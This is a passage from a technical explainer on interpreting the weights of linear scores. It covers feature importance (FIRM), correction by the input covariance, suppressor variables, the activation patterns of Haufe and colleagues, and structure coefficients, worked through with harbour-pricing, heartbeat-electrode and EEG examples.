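The approximation fails completely for a U-shaped dependence. Suppose a score predicts a household's daily electricity use as two units for each hour that its heating or air conditioning runs. Days at 0, 20 and 40 degrees are equally common. The system runs for six hours on the cold and hot days and not at all on the mild days, so the scores are 12, 0 and 12. Temperature determines the score exactly, and its FIRM is 5.7, the full standard deviation of the score. But the best straight line through the three points is flat, so the formula gives temperature an importance of zero. Neither a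 positive nor a negative sign would describe this dependence, because the score falls and then rises with temperature. A scatter plot of the score against each input will usually show whether a line is a fair summary.

### The two-class example

In the example of Haufe and colleagues, x₁ separates the classes and x₂ is a suppressor, yet the best weights are (1, 2). The covariance matrix in Q covers all the data, so it includes the spread between the classes as well as the spread within them. The class means are 1.5 and −1.5 for x₁, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to its within-class variance of 1.02. The means of x₂ are equal, so nothing else changes:

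[ 3.27  −0.30 ]
[ −0.30  0.15 ].

Multiplying this matrix by the weights gives

Σw = (3.27 − 2 × 0.30, −0.30 + 2 × 0.15) = (2.67, 0),

and dividing by the standard deviations, 1.81 and 0.39, gives Q = (1.48, 0). The input with twice the weight has no importance.

The standardised weights β are 1.81 and 0.77, and the correlation between the inputs is −0.43. The second entry of R β is the second input's own weight plus the correlation times the first input's weight, 0.77 + (−0.43 × 1.81), which is approximately zero. When x₂ is high, its own term raises the score, but x₁ tends to be low, which lowers the score by the same amount on average. Haufe and colleagues get the same direction, (1, 0), with their activation pattern, which divides Σw by the variance of the score.

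These inputs are a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each class, and such a mixture is not normal. Q is therefore the straight-line version of FIRM here, so we should check it against the exact definition. The two agree for x₂. When x₂ = t, the average of x₁ over both classes is −2t, so the average score is −2t + 2t = 0 for every t. Wilming and colleagues prove that the suppressor's exact FIRM is also zero in a general version of this example, with any variances and any correlation within the classes.

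The expected score given x₁ follows a curve whose slope is about 1.7 midway between the classes and drops towards 0.4 far outside them. Near the middle, a higher x₁ mostly reflects a greater chance of belonging to the upper class, and x₂ does not offset that. Further out, a higher x₁ mostly reflects noise, much of which the term 2x₂ cancels. The exact standard deviation of the curve is 1.505, and the straight-line approximation gives 1.477, which is only about 2% too low.

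With the heavy ridge penalty, the weights are (1, 0.1) and the same calculation gives Q = (1.79, −0.74). The importance of x₂ is therefore not zero, even though its small weight seemed to reflect its irrelevance. The score still contains most of the noise in x₁, and x₂ is correlated with that noise. Q measures how each input relates to the trained score, so the suppressor's importance is zero only if the score removes the noise that the two inputs share.

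### Near-duplicate inputs

Q is much less sensitive than the weights to how a fitting method splits weight between near-duplicate inputs. The two standardised inputs in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.95. Since both standard deviations are 1, Q is R w, so each input's entry in Q is its own weight plus 0.95 times the other's.

| Method | Weights | Q | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
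| Least squares | 0.90, −0.10 | 0.80, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.94 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.1 | 0.70, 0 | 0.70, 0.67 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 0.54, 0.21 | 0.75, 0.73 | 1.00, 0.97 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.5 | 0.36, 0.27 | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.99, 0.98 |

The second input's weight ranges from −11% to 75% of the first's, but its value in Q is always between 94% and 99% of the first's. The rows still differ in Q mainly because stronger penalties shrink the whole score. Dividing by the score's standard deviation, as in the last column, removes most of these differences.

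Zien and colleagues illustrate this with two idealised solutions for a pair of standardised inputs with correlation ρ. A lasso solution with weights (w, 0) gives Q = (w, ρw), while a ridge solution with weights (w/2, w/2) gives w(1 + ρ)/2 for both inputs. With w = 1 and ρ = 0.95, Q is (1.00, 0.95) for the lasso and (0.975, 0.975) for ridge. If a new sample moved the lasso's weight to the other input, the weights would change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but Q would only change from (1.00, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.00).

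Q is also less sensitive than the least-squares weights to small changes in the data. Raising the second input's correlation with the target from 0.75 to 0.77 changed its weight from −0.10 to 0.10, but its entry in Q rises only from 0.75 to 0.77. Least squares magnifies the small difference when it multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix, and multiplying by the covariance matrix undoes that step.

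The drawback of this stability is that Q doesn't divide the score among the inputs. Suppose ten standardised inputs have correlations of 0.95 with one another, and ridge gives each a weight of 0.1. Each then has a Q of 0.1 + 9 × 0.095 = 0.955. An eleventh input, uncorrelated with the others and with a weight of 0.9, has a Q of 0.9 and ranks last, although it contributes nearly as much to the variance of the score as the other ten combined.

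## When does the corrected vector agree with the plain weights?

In the last example, the input with by far the largest weight ranked last after the correction. With some other data, the correction changes nothing or multiplies every entry by the same number, which preserves the ranking. Since Q = D⁻¹Σw, the outcome depends on the standard deviations and correlations of the inputs, and also on the weights when the correlations are not zero.

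### Inputs of −1 and +1

In the strictest case that Zien and colleagues consider, each input is −1 or +1 and every combination is equally common. With three inputs, for example, each of the eight combinations has probability 1/8. When xⱼ = +1, every other input is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the other terms average zero and the average score is b + wⱼ. When xⱼ = −1, the average score is b − wⱼ. The formula for two-valued inputs then gives Qⱼ = 2wⱼ × 0.5 = wⱼ.

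The dealer's second harbour fits this description. If we code 6 metres and three berths as −1, and 10 metres and five berths as +1, the dealer's score becomes 10x₁ + 4x₂ + 36. All four types of boat are equally common there, so Q = (10, 4), the same as the weights.

The corrected vector can differ from the plain weights even when each input takes its two values equally often. The first harbour also has four boats of each length and four with each number of berths. Balanced inputs of −1 and +1 have a standard deviation of 1, so D drops out and Q = Σw, but Σ can still contain nonzero covariances. The covariance of two such inputs is the fraction of cases in which they match minus the fraction in which they differ. In the first harbour, the inputs match for six of the eight boats, so the covariance is 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5, and Q is (12, 9) instead of (10, 4).

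Q equals w for every choice of weights only if D⁻¹Σ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The zeros require uncorrelated inputs. Each diagonal entry is a variance divided by a standard deviation, which equals the standard deviation, so every input must have a standard deviation of 1. These conditions are weaker than requiring every combination of input values to be equally common. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coins coded as −1 and +1, and x₃ is their product. Only four of the eight combinations occur, but no two of the inputs are correlated, and Q = w.

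### Uncorrelated inputs with different spreads

If the inputs are uncorrelated but their standard deviations differ, Σ = D², so Q = Dw, which is the vector of standardised weights β. A balanced input coded as 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1/2, so its importance is w/2. An input spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√3, so its importance is w/√3, or about 0.58w. In each case w is the weight for that coding, since recoding an input changes its weight but not its importance.

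Differences in spread can change the ranking even when the inputs are uncorrelated. A weight of 1 on an input that is +1 or −1 equally often gives an importance of 1, whereas a weight of 1.5 on an input spread evenly from −1 to 1 gives 0.87.

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, tested a related measure on inputs of this sort, simulating 1,000 cases with two independent inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and weights of 3 and −5. Their measure is the standard deviation of the partial dependence, which is the average score after setting one input to a given value in every case and leaving the other inputs unchanged. Its theoretical value is |w|/√12, or 0.87 and 1.44 for these weights. Their estimates were 0.90 and 1.48, and the ratio between them, 1.65, is close to the 1.67 ratio between the absolute weights. FIRM, which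 lets the other inputs vary with the one being set, would give the same theoretical values here because the inputs are independent.

Other simple measures also agree when the inputs are uncorrelated. *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (2026) describes squared correlations with the target and squared standardised weights as sufficient in that case. A regression's t-statistics, which divide each weight by its standard error, are then proportional to β as well. Partial correlations rank inputs exactly as t-statistics do, so they also put uncorrelated inputs in the same order as the ordinary correlations with the target. Their values still differ from those correlations, which is the objection *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* raises.

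The activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues is proportional to the weights, whatever they are, only if the electrodes are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The pattern contains Σw without the division by standard deviations, so an uncorrelated input gets its weight times its variance. If two uncorrelated electrodes have equal weights but one has three times the standard deviation of the other, their values in the pattern differ by a factor of nine. Haufe and colleagues mention only the requirement that the electrodes be uncorrelated, and they add that real neuroimaging data hardly ever meet it.

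### When correlated inputs still give the same proportions

Uncorrelated inputs are the only ones for which Q is proportional to β for every set of weights. With correlated inputs it can still happen for particular weights. Q is proportional to β if Q = λβ for some number λ, and since Q = Rβ, this means

Rβ = λβ.

A non-zero vector that satisfies this equation is called an eigenvector of R, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector by R scales every entry by λ, so the entries keep the same proportions. Q is proportional to β if and only if β is an eigenvector of R.

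The simplest example has d inputs that all have the same correlation r with one another. Writing S for the sum of their standardised weights, we get

Qⱼ = βⱼ + r(S − βⱼ) = (1 − r)βⱼ + rS.

If all the standardised weights are equal, S is dβⱼ and each entry of Q is its standardised weight multiplied by 1 + (d − 1)r. The correction therefore multiplied the weight of each of the ten near-duplicates by 9.55 and did not change their order relative to one another.

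A vector of standardised weights that add up to zero is also an eigenvector, because the term rS is zero and every entry is multiplied by 1 − r. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, the weights (1, −1) become (0.05, −0.05), because the inputs' contributions mostly cancel.

*Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable* (2018) proves that as all the correlations in a group approach 1, the largest eigenvalue of R approaches the number of inputs, its eigenvector approaches a vector with equal entries, and all the other eigenvalues approach zero. The proof doesn't assume that the correlations are equal. When they are all close to 1, Q therefore gives every input in the group nearly the same importance, close to the sum of the group's standardised weights.

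Categories are a more practical example. Zien and colleagues note that one can code a category as a set of 0/1 inputs, one for each possible value. These inputs can't be independent, since exactly one is 1 in each case. If there are K equally common values, each pair of inputs has a correlation of −1/(K − 1). Suppose boats have engines of three equally common makes, with weights of 0, 1 and 2. The corrected importances are −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The make with a weight of 1 has an importance of 0 because boats with that engine get the average score. The make with a weight of 0 has a negative importance because its boats score below average.

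Changing the weights to −1, 0 and 1 and raising the constant by 1 would leave every boat's score unchanged. Q would still be −0.71, 0 and 0.71, but it would now be proportional to the weights. So whether the two vectors agree can depend on an arbitrary choice about how to write the score. Software often sets one category's weight to zero and measures the others against it, and then the two vectors usually won't agree.

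When β is not an eigenvector of R, the possible angle between Q and β depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are. In *Correlation Weights in Multiple Regression*, Waller and Jones (2010) studied how well a score predicts when it weights each input by its correlation with the target instead of by its least-squares weight. For least squares with a standardised target, those correlations are the entries of Q. Waller and Jones found that the condition number of R (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) and the direction of the correlation weights relative to the eigenvectors are especially important for how well these weights predict. If the condition number is close to 1, R rescales every direction by about the same factor, so Q and β are nearly proportional for any weights.

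Whitening, which transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated, does not always bring a suppressor's weight to zero. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) shows this for a two-input example, and we can see why in the two-class example of Haufe and colleagues. Symmetric whitening, which keeps each new input as close as possible to an old one, replaces β by R^½β, where R^½ is the matrix that gives R when multiplied by itself. This reduces the suppressor's weight from 0.77 to 0.36, whereas multiplying by R reduces it to zero. The new weights equal the corrected importances of the whitened inputs, but each whitened input is a mixture of both electrodes.

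### A ranking that changes

With only two inputs, the correction can't change which has the larger importance in absolute value. From Q₁ = β₁ + rβ₂ and Q₂ = β₂ + rβ₁ it follows that

Q₁² − Q₂² = (1 − r²)(β₁² − β₂²),

and 1 − r² is never negative. This is why length stayed ahead of berths in the harbour, although by less.

Three inputs are enough for the corrected vector to rank the inputs differently from the plain weights. In the table, the standardised weights are (1, −0.5, 0) and every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5. Each row shows how much the average score changes when one input is one standard deviation higher and the others shift as their correlations with it predict.

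| Input | Change through x₁ | Change through x₂ | Change through x₃ | Total (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The inputs rank x₁, x₂, x₃ by the size of their weights, but x₁, x₃, x₂ by Q. A higher x₂ lowers the score directly, but it comes with a higher x₁, which raises the score by the same amount. x₃ has zero weight, but it rises and falls with both x₁ and x₂, and x₁ has the stronger effect on the score.

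The new ranking isn't better for every purpose. Dropping x₂ because its Q is zero would change the score, but dropping x₃ would not. *A note on marginal correlation based screening* (2017) warns of this error in choosing inputs for a prediction, using an example where the inputs are equally correlated with each other. The four inputs that matter for the prediction have much smaller correlations with the target than all the irrelevant ones, so keeping only the inputs with the highest correlations would discard those four.

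### Features made from several inputs

A linear score has no separate weight for a condition that combines inputs, such as "both xⱼ and xₖ are +1", so there is no single weight for the condition's importance to agree with. For any two-valued feature f, the importance is

Q_f = the sum of βₖ × Corr(f, xₖ) over all inputs k.

If all combinations of −1 and +1 are equally common, the condition that both inputs are +1 has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of the two inputs and zero with all others. Its importance is therefore again (wⱼ + wₖ)/√3. In the second harbour, being a long boat with five berths has an importance of (10 + 4)/√3 = 8.1. Being a long boat with only three berths has an importance of (10 − 4)/√3 = 3.5, where the 4 is subtracted because having three berths goes with a lower value of x₂. For a condition that m inputs are all +1, the importance is the sum of the m weights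 divided by √(2ᵐ − 1), so the divisor for three inputs is √7.

The condition that xⱼ differs from xₖ is uncorrelated with both inputs, so its importance is zero. In the second harbour, the average score is 36 both for mixed boats (long with few berths, or short with many) and for the rest.

In the first harbour, correlation raises the importance of being long with five berths from 8.1 to 10.8, but the importance of being mixed stays zero because the two mixed types are still equally common. A third input can make the importance of being mixed non-zero. If x₃ is the product of x₁ and x₂, it equals −1 exactly when they differ, so the importance of being mixed is |w₃|. No two of these three inputs are correlated, and Q = w for each input on its own, but a condition on several inputs can still have side effects.

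### A quick check

Dividing each entry of Q = Rβ by the matching entry of β shows whether the correction matters. If all the ratios are equal, and any input with a zero weight also has a Q of zero, then β is an eigenvector of R and the two vectors give the same relative importances. In the correlated harbour the ratios are 1.2 for length and 2.25 for berths, so the relative importances differ. Ranking the inputs by the absolute values of each vector shows whether their order changes too. Where two inputs have changed places, the separate products rⱼₖβₖ, laid out as in the table above, show which correlations are responsible.

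Q can differ substantially from β even when R has no large correlations. Suppose 100 inputs each have a standardised weight of 0.1, another has a weight of zero, and every correlation between inputs is 0.05. Q is then 0.595 for each of the 100 inputs and 0.5 for the input with zero weight. In general, Qⱼ differs from βⱼ by at most the largest absolute correlation times the sum of the absolute values of the other standardised weights. For the input with zero weight, this limit is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which equals the actual difference.

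Dividing Q by the standard deviation of the score gives each input's correlation with the score, which social scientists call a structure coefficient. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* recommends reading these coefficients alongside β, and cites a simulation by Jiang and Smith in which the coefficients increased as the inputs became more correlated. We would expect this from the formula when the weights and correlations are mostly positive.

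The name of the function vi_firm in the R package vip can cause confusion. R Documentation's *Variance-based variable importance* describes it as a simple FIRM approach, but it uses the partial dependence measure of Greenwell and colleagues. That measure leaves the other inputs unchanged as one input varies, so for continuous inputs the function gives roughly the absolute values of β, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Comparing its output with β would wrongly suggest that the correction makes no difference.

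## What does the correction reveal about the data that simple correlations do not?

FIRM measures how the average score changes with an input. Haufe and colleagues measured the reverse, how each input changes with the score. Their activation pattern a differs from Q only by scale factors, but they explain more clearly why weights mislead. One objection to the pattern is that, for least squares, it is proportional to each input's covariance with the target, which anyone can compute without training a score.

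### Backward and forward models

A backward model starts from the data and extracts some hidden quantity, such as the strength of a brain signal. A linear score is a backward model. A forward model starts from the hidden quantity and describes how it appears in the data:

x = a s + ε.

Here s is the quantity, a lists how strongly s appears in each input, and ε is everything else in the inputs. When s is a known target, neuroscientists call the backward direction decoding and the forward direction encoding.

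The two-class example follows a forward model by construction. If we code the classes as +½ and −½, the inputs are (3, 0) times the code, plus noise. The forward vector is therefore (3, 0), while the best backward weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The weights differ from the forward vector because they both amplify the signal, for which the best direction would be (1, 0), and cancel noise, which requires the second input. Each weight is a single number, so we can't tell from it how much of it serves each purpose.

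Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a decoder of pictures or sounds works from effect to cause, since the stimulus causes the brain's response. But if researchers switch neurons on with light and record how an animal behaves, brain activity is the cause. Haufe and colleagues say that interpretable parameters would then require a forward model of the behaviour.

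### The activation-pattern theorem

The theorem covers several scores at once. Let each column of a matrix W hold the weights of one score, so that s = Wᵀx is the list of scores, and subtract the mean from every input. We want a forward model

x = A s + ε

in which the remainder ε is uncorrelated with every score. This condition ensures that the term A s contains everything about the inputs that a linear function of the scores can predict. Haufe and colleagues prove that exactly one matrix satisfies it:

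A = Σ_x W Σ_s⁻¹,

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_s that of the scores.

The formula follows from taking the covariance of both sides of the forward model with s. The left side becomes Cov(x, Wᵀx) = Σ_x W, and the right side becomes A Σ_s because ε is uncorrelated with s. Setting these equal and multiplying on the right by Σ_s⁻¹ gives the formula. The inverse exists as long as no score is a weighted sum of the others. Conversely, if we define A by the formula, the covariance of the remainder x − As with the scores is Σ_x W − A Σ_s = 0, so such a forward model always exists.

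With one score, Σ_s is just the variance of the score, and the theorem reduces to

a = Σw/Var(s), or aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s)/Var(s).

This is the least-squares slope of input j against the score. In the harbour with correlated inputs, Σw is (24, 9) and the score's variance is 156, so a is (0.154, 0.058). If one boat scores 10 higher than another, we expect it to be about 1.5 metres longer and to have about 0.6 more berths. Multiplying these slopes by the dealer's weights and adding gives 5 × 0.154 + 4 × 0.058 = 1. The sum is 1 for any linear score, because w·Σw is the variance of the score.

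Since Qⱼ is (Σw)ⱼ divided by the standard deviation of input j,

aⱼ = Qⱼ × sd(xⱼ)/Var(s).

The variance of the score is a common factor, so a and Q can rank the inputs differently only if the inputs' standard deviations differ.

The theorem holds for any weights, even random ones, so having a forward model isn't evidence that the score corresponds to anything real. The model also doesn't have to describe causes. For example, a high score doesn't make a boat longer. Haufe and colleagues accept that the quality of a pattern is limited by the quality of the score it comes from.

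### Several scores

The formula needs Σ_s⁻¹ to account for correlations between scores. In the heartbeat example, the first electrode records signal plus heartbeat and the second records only the heartbeat. Suppose this time that signal and heartbeat each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If we extract only the signal, the pattern is (1.5, 0.5). The second entry is non-zero because the heartbeat tends to rise with the signal. If we extract the heartbeat as a second score, the theorem gives (1, 0) for the signal and (1, 1) for the heartbeat, which matches how the electrodes mix them.

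With a single target, the pattern also includes inputs that reflect other processes correlated with the target. Haufe and colleagues don't regard this as an error, since those inputs do depend statistically on the target. They add that data analysis can't establish whether two brain processes are naturally linked or vary together because the experiment was badly designed.

The theorem removes the problem of correlated inputs, but a similar problem arises with several correlated scores. The pattern's entries are least-squares weights for predicting each input from all the scores, so when the scores are correlated, each entry describes the effect of one score with the others held fixed. This makes the entries hard to interpret in the same way as the raw weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn of this difficulty in encoding models whose predictors are correlated.

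If there are as many scores as inputs, A is the inverse of Wᵀ, and we can compute it from the weights alone. With fewer scores there is no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, doesn't correct anything. For a single score, it divides every weight by the sum of the squared weights, so in the two-class example the result would still be in the ratio 1 to 2.

### The simulation

Haufe and colleagues tested the patterns on simulated data with 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in two patches of opposite sign, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so it overlapped the signal in one patch. The signal's strength was the class label, +1 or −1, plus normal noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, with 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% further noise. For each dataset,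 they drew the covariance matrix of this further noise at random.

They trained three classifiers by logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of a class as a linear score. One had no penalty, one had a lasso penalty and one had a ridge penalty. The table shows how closely each vector matched the signal's true pattern, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Vector | Correlation with the true pattern |
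|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the class | 0.87 |
| Each channel's covariance with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Activation patterns of the three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

(The paper's text attributes the 0.44 to ordinary least squares, but the method it describes is unpenalized logistic regression.) All three classifiers had large, mostly negative weights in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. These weights barely changed from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. Like the weight on the heartbeat electrode, they subtract the distractor from the upper left corner.

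The penalties brought the weights noticeably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that regularisation (using such penalties) can't make weights easier to interpret. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (2016) proposes restricting that conclusion to cases where accuracy is the only criterion for choosing the model. In its toy data, few inputs carried the signal, but because of noise, the most accurate score was not sparse. A criterion that also included interpretability favoured the sparse score. This helped because sparsity was the right assumption for those data, but in practice one rarely knows whether it is.

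Each channel's correlation with the class did worse than its covariance because the distractor increased the variance of the upper left channels. This lowered their correlations, even though the signal was as strong there as in the lower left. For instance, suppose two channels contain the same signal with a variance of 1, and one of them also contains a distractor with a variance of 36. Both have a covariance of 1 with the signal, but their correlations with it are 1 and 0.16.

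*Q* is proportional to each input's correlation with the score, so it should underrate the noisy channels in the same way. This means *a* is better for mapping how strongly a signal reaches each channel, while *Q* is better for measuring how closely each channel follows the score.

Haufe and colleagues also describe a situation that favours correlation over covariance, in which a recording contains a large artefact that happens to be slightly correlated with the target. With a standardised target, a channel with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 has a covariance of 0.8. An artefact with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 has a covariance of 1, so it would rank first by covariance.

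### Brain recordings without a target

For a test on real data, the researchers used a five-minute electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, from 59 scalp electrodes. The subject sat relaxed in a parked car with his eyes closed, a state in which rhythms of 8 to 13 cycles per second are strong. The researchers extracted five scores in which these rhythms were stronger than those at neighbouring frequencies. They then tested how well a single dipole, a point source of current in the brain, could account for each score's weights and for its activation pattern.

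The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the scalp potentials of their best-fitting dipoles, compared with only 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights. The dipoles fitted to the patterns lay in central and occipital areas, consistent with known rhythms of the motor and visual systems. The dipoles fitted to the weights all lay at the surface of the brain, and would have ended up in the skull or skin if the search had included those tissues. The largest weights were at central electrodes even for three scores that came from the back of the head.

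The researchers acknowledge that fitting dipoles to weights makes no physical sense and did it only as a demonstration. Nobody knows the true sources in this recording, so a good fit shows that the patterns are physically plausible, not that they are correct. Still, a single source accounts almost perfectly for the readings at 59 electrodes, which is strong evidence that the patterns describe the physics better than the weights do.

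The weights and patterns differed less in recordings from an anaesthetised macaque. These combined an electrode in the visual cortex with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen. The method found one set of weights for each kind of measurement, so that the two resulting scores were as highly correlated as possible. The weights already peaked near the electrode and at a delay of about 5 seconds, as expected. The patterns were smoother and also showed a dip after about 15 seconds, consistent with earlier reports on the blood response.

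### Does training a score add anything?

Inserting the least-squares weights, Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y), into the formula for the pattern gives

a = Σ Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y)/Var(s) = Cov(x, y)/Var(s).

The covariance matrix and its inverse cancel, leaving each input's covariance with the target, divided by a common factor. Similarly, Qⱼ becomes Corr(xⱼ, y) × sd(y). We could calculate either vector, up to a constant, by considering each input separately. LDA is a special case of least squares, so its pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. In the two-class example, that difference is (3, 0), which we can calculate from the data without knowing the weights.

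Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that least squares and LDA improve the prediction of the target but don't make the results more interpretable than a one-at-a-time analysis. Their simulation supports this, since covariance did as well as the patterns. The simulated data made this outcome likely, because the channels were normally distributed within each class and the classes had the same covariance matrix. For such data, the weights from logistic regression without a penalty approach the direction of LDA's weights as the sample grows.

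Statisticians had debated the same point for decades in connection with structure coefficients, the inputs' correlations with the score. For least squares, the structure coefficient of input j is

Corr(xⱼ, s) = Corr(xⱼ, y)/R,

where R here stands for the correlation between the score and the target. In the two-class example, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the score has one of 0.92, so the structure coefficient of x₁ is 0.83/0.92 = 0.90.

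Rencher (1988), in *On the Use of Correlations to Interpret Canonical Functions*, objected to these coefficients both for scores that separate groups, as in LDA, and for pairs of scores that link two sets of variables. He argued that weights converted to correlations "merely reproduce univariate statistic values" and are useless for judging a variable in the context of the others. Rencher (1992), in *Interpretation of Canonical Discriminant Functions, Canonical Variates, and Principal Components*, identifies the standardised weights as the ones that provide information about the variables' joint contribution.

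We can see what he meant in one of Nickerson and Brown's cases, where the inputs have correlations of 0.44 and 0.10 with the target and 0.6 with each other. On its own, x₁ has a standardised weight of 0.44. Adding x₂ raises this to 0.59, but Q for x₁ stays at 0.44. Least squares gives the same Q for x₁ however many inputs we add. The structure coefficients change only because R does, and R is the same for every input, so their ranking stays the same.

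Rencher's algebra is right, and it shows that structure coefficients can't measure what an input adds to the others. They may still be useful for other questions. For example, a surgeon who wants to know where a signal appears wants an answer for each electrode that doesn't depend on which other electrodes were in the model.

Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, recommend using both the weights and the inputs' correlations with the target. Citing Courville and Thompson (2001), among others, they observe that researchers rely heavily on standardised weights. They consider these weights a reasonable starting point but say that correlated inputs call for at least one further measure. An input with a large, statistically significant weight and almost no correlation with the target is probably a suppressor, which cannot be identified from either number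 alone. Nathans et al. also note that correlations are less sensitive to sampling error than standardised weights are. For a score trained by least squares, however, their advice requires only these two sets of numbers, so it gives no reason to calculate Σw as well.

### When the two analyses differ

The cancellation is exact only for least squares without a penalty. Ridge regression uses w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(x, y), where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix, so

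Σw = Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(x, y).

This multiplies the covariance with the target by v/(v + λ) along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue v. The covariance keeps most of its value in directions where the inputs vary a lot and shrinks towards zero in the others. The near-duplicate inputs, which have a correlation of 0.95, have eigenvalues of 1.95 for their sum and 0.05 for their difference. A penalty of 0.5 multiplies the covariance by 0.80 along the sum and by only 0.09 along the difference. This is why Q was 0.62 and 0.61 with that penalty, although the inputs' correlations with the target are 0.80 and 0.75.

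Haufe and colleagues describe the pattern under a very strong penalty as the least-squares pattern smoothed by the covariance of the data. Smoothing helps if the difference between 0.80 and 0.75 is due to chance, but does harm if the difference is real. It does harm in the two-class example, where the heavy ridge penalty gave the suppressor a non-zero importance. The pattern from penalised training therefore differs from a one-at-a-time analysis of the target, but is not necessarily a better guide to the target.

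Researchers outside neuroscience also use patterns from penalised scores. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies the one-score formula to ridge regressions on features of spongy bone. It calculates a pattern for each training set, rescales it to length 1 and averages the results. Because of the ridge penalty, these patterns need not match the features' covariances with the target.

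The case for training a score is stronger when only some of the data have labels. In the original heartbeat example, signal and heartbeat are independent. Suppose we know the true signal for only 20 readings, in which it happens to have a covariance of 0.4 with the heartbeat. If we analyse each electrode separately in these readings, the second electrode has a covariance of 0.4 with the signal, although it records none of the signal. Least squares still finds the weights (1, −1), because the difference between the electrodes equals the signal in every reading. If we apply these weights to a long unlabelled recording, the second electrode's covariance with the score is almost zero.

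The same distinction appears in a formula for FIRM in Haufe and colleagues' appendix. The formula multiplies the true covariance matrix by the inverse of the covariance matrix estimated from the sample, and the two cancel only when there are enough data. The heartbeat example is a favourable case because the score recovers the signal perfectly. With noisy labels, the weights contain errors that no amount of unlabelled data can remove.

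Sometimes the data include no target. The five EEG scores came from a search for strong rhythms, without labels for the strength of a particular source at each moment. In the 64-channel simulation, Haufe and colleagues also ran independent component analysis, which looks for weighted sums that are statistically independent. They made the signal the only component without a normal distribution so that the method could find it without labels. The method's weights for the signal were again misleading in the upper right corner, and the corresponding pattern again resembled the true one. A one-at-a-time analysis would have had no target to correlate the channels with until the method had extracted the score.

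Lastly, we may want to explain the score itself. In the third harbour, length and berths have no covariance with price, but the dealer's old score still has the pattern (0.154, 0.058), which correctly describes which boats the dealer rates highly. The calculation is as simple as a one-at-a-time analysis of the target, but uses the score in place of the price.

### Accurate scores have similar patterns

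When a score is accurate, an input's correlation with the score is nearly the same as its correlation with the target. If the score and target have correlation r, an input uncorrelated with the target can have a correlation of at most √(1 − r²) in absolute value with the score. This limit is 0.14 when r is 0.99, but 0.44 when r is 0.9. The objection about least squares therefore applies approximately to any training method that predicts the target very well.

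In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) trained two linear scores to predict people's ages from 2,600 brain scans. One score could use only a box-shaped region around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and the other could use only one hemisphere. Both had average errors within 6% of an unrestricted score's. Their weights covered very different regions, but their activation patterns looked nearly the same, and both patterns resembled a map calculated from the real ages.

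This is because the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. Mauri and colleagues show that it has the same formula as a regression of each voxel (a small cube of the scan) on age, with predicted ages in place of real ones. They call the technique highly misleading as an explanation of how a score makes its predictions, and their example shows that we can't tell from the patterns which voxels a score uses. The example is a weaker objection to using the patterns as maps of where age appears in the brain, since both scores produced roughly the same map as the real ages.

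When real targets are available, one can also start with the forward model. Mauri and colleagues regress the voxels on age to get an interpretable map, then estimate the covariance matrix C of the remaining noise. The prediction weights are C⁻¹ times the map. Haufe and colleagues suggest a related use of their theorem. If a signal's pattern is known from one recording, solving the formula for W gives weights for another recording with the same signal but different noise.

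### What a poor score does to its pattern

If a score still contains noise, the pattern computed from it does too. In the heartbeat example, when the signal and heartbeat are independent and each has a variance of 1, the correct pattern for the signal is (1, 0). The table shows what happens when the second electrode's weight is too small to cancel the heartbeat.

| Weights | Correlation of score with signal | Activation pattern | Second entry as a share of the first |
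|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0 | 0% |
| 1, −0.8 | 0.98 | 1.15, 0.19 | 17% |
| 1, −0.5 | 0.89 | 1.20, 0.40 | 33% |
| 1, 0 | 0.71 | 1.00, 0.50 | 50% |

Even when a score has a correlation of 0.98 with the signal, the second electrode's pattern entry is a sixth of the first electrode's. In the last row, the second electrode has a weight of zero, but its entry is half as large as the first's. Each pattern accurately describes its own score, which contains some heartbeat, but only the first pattern accurately maps the signal.

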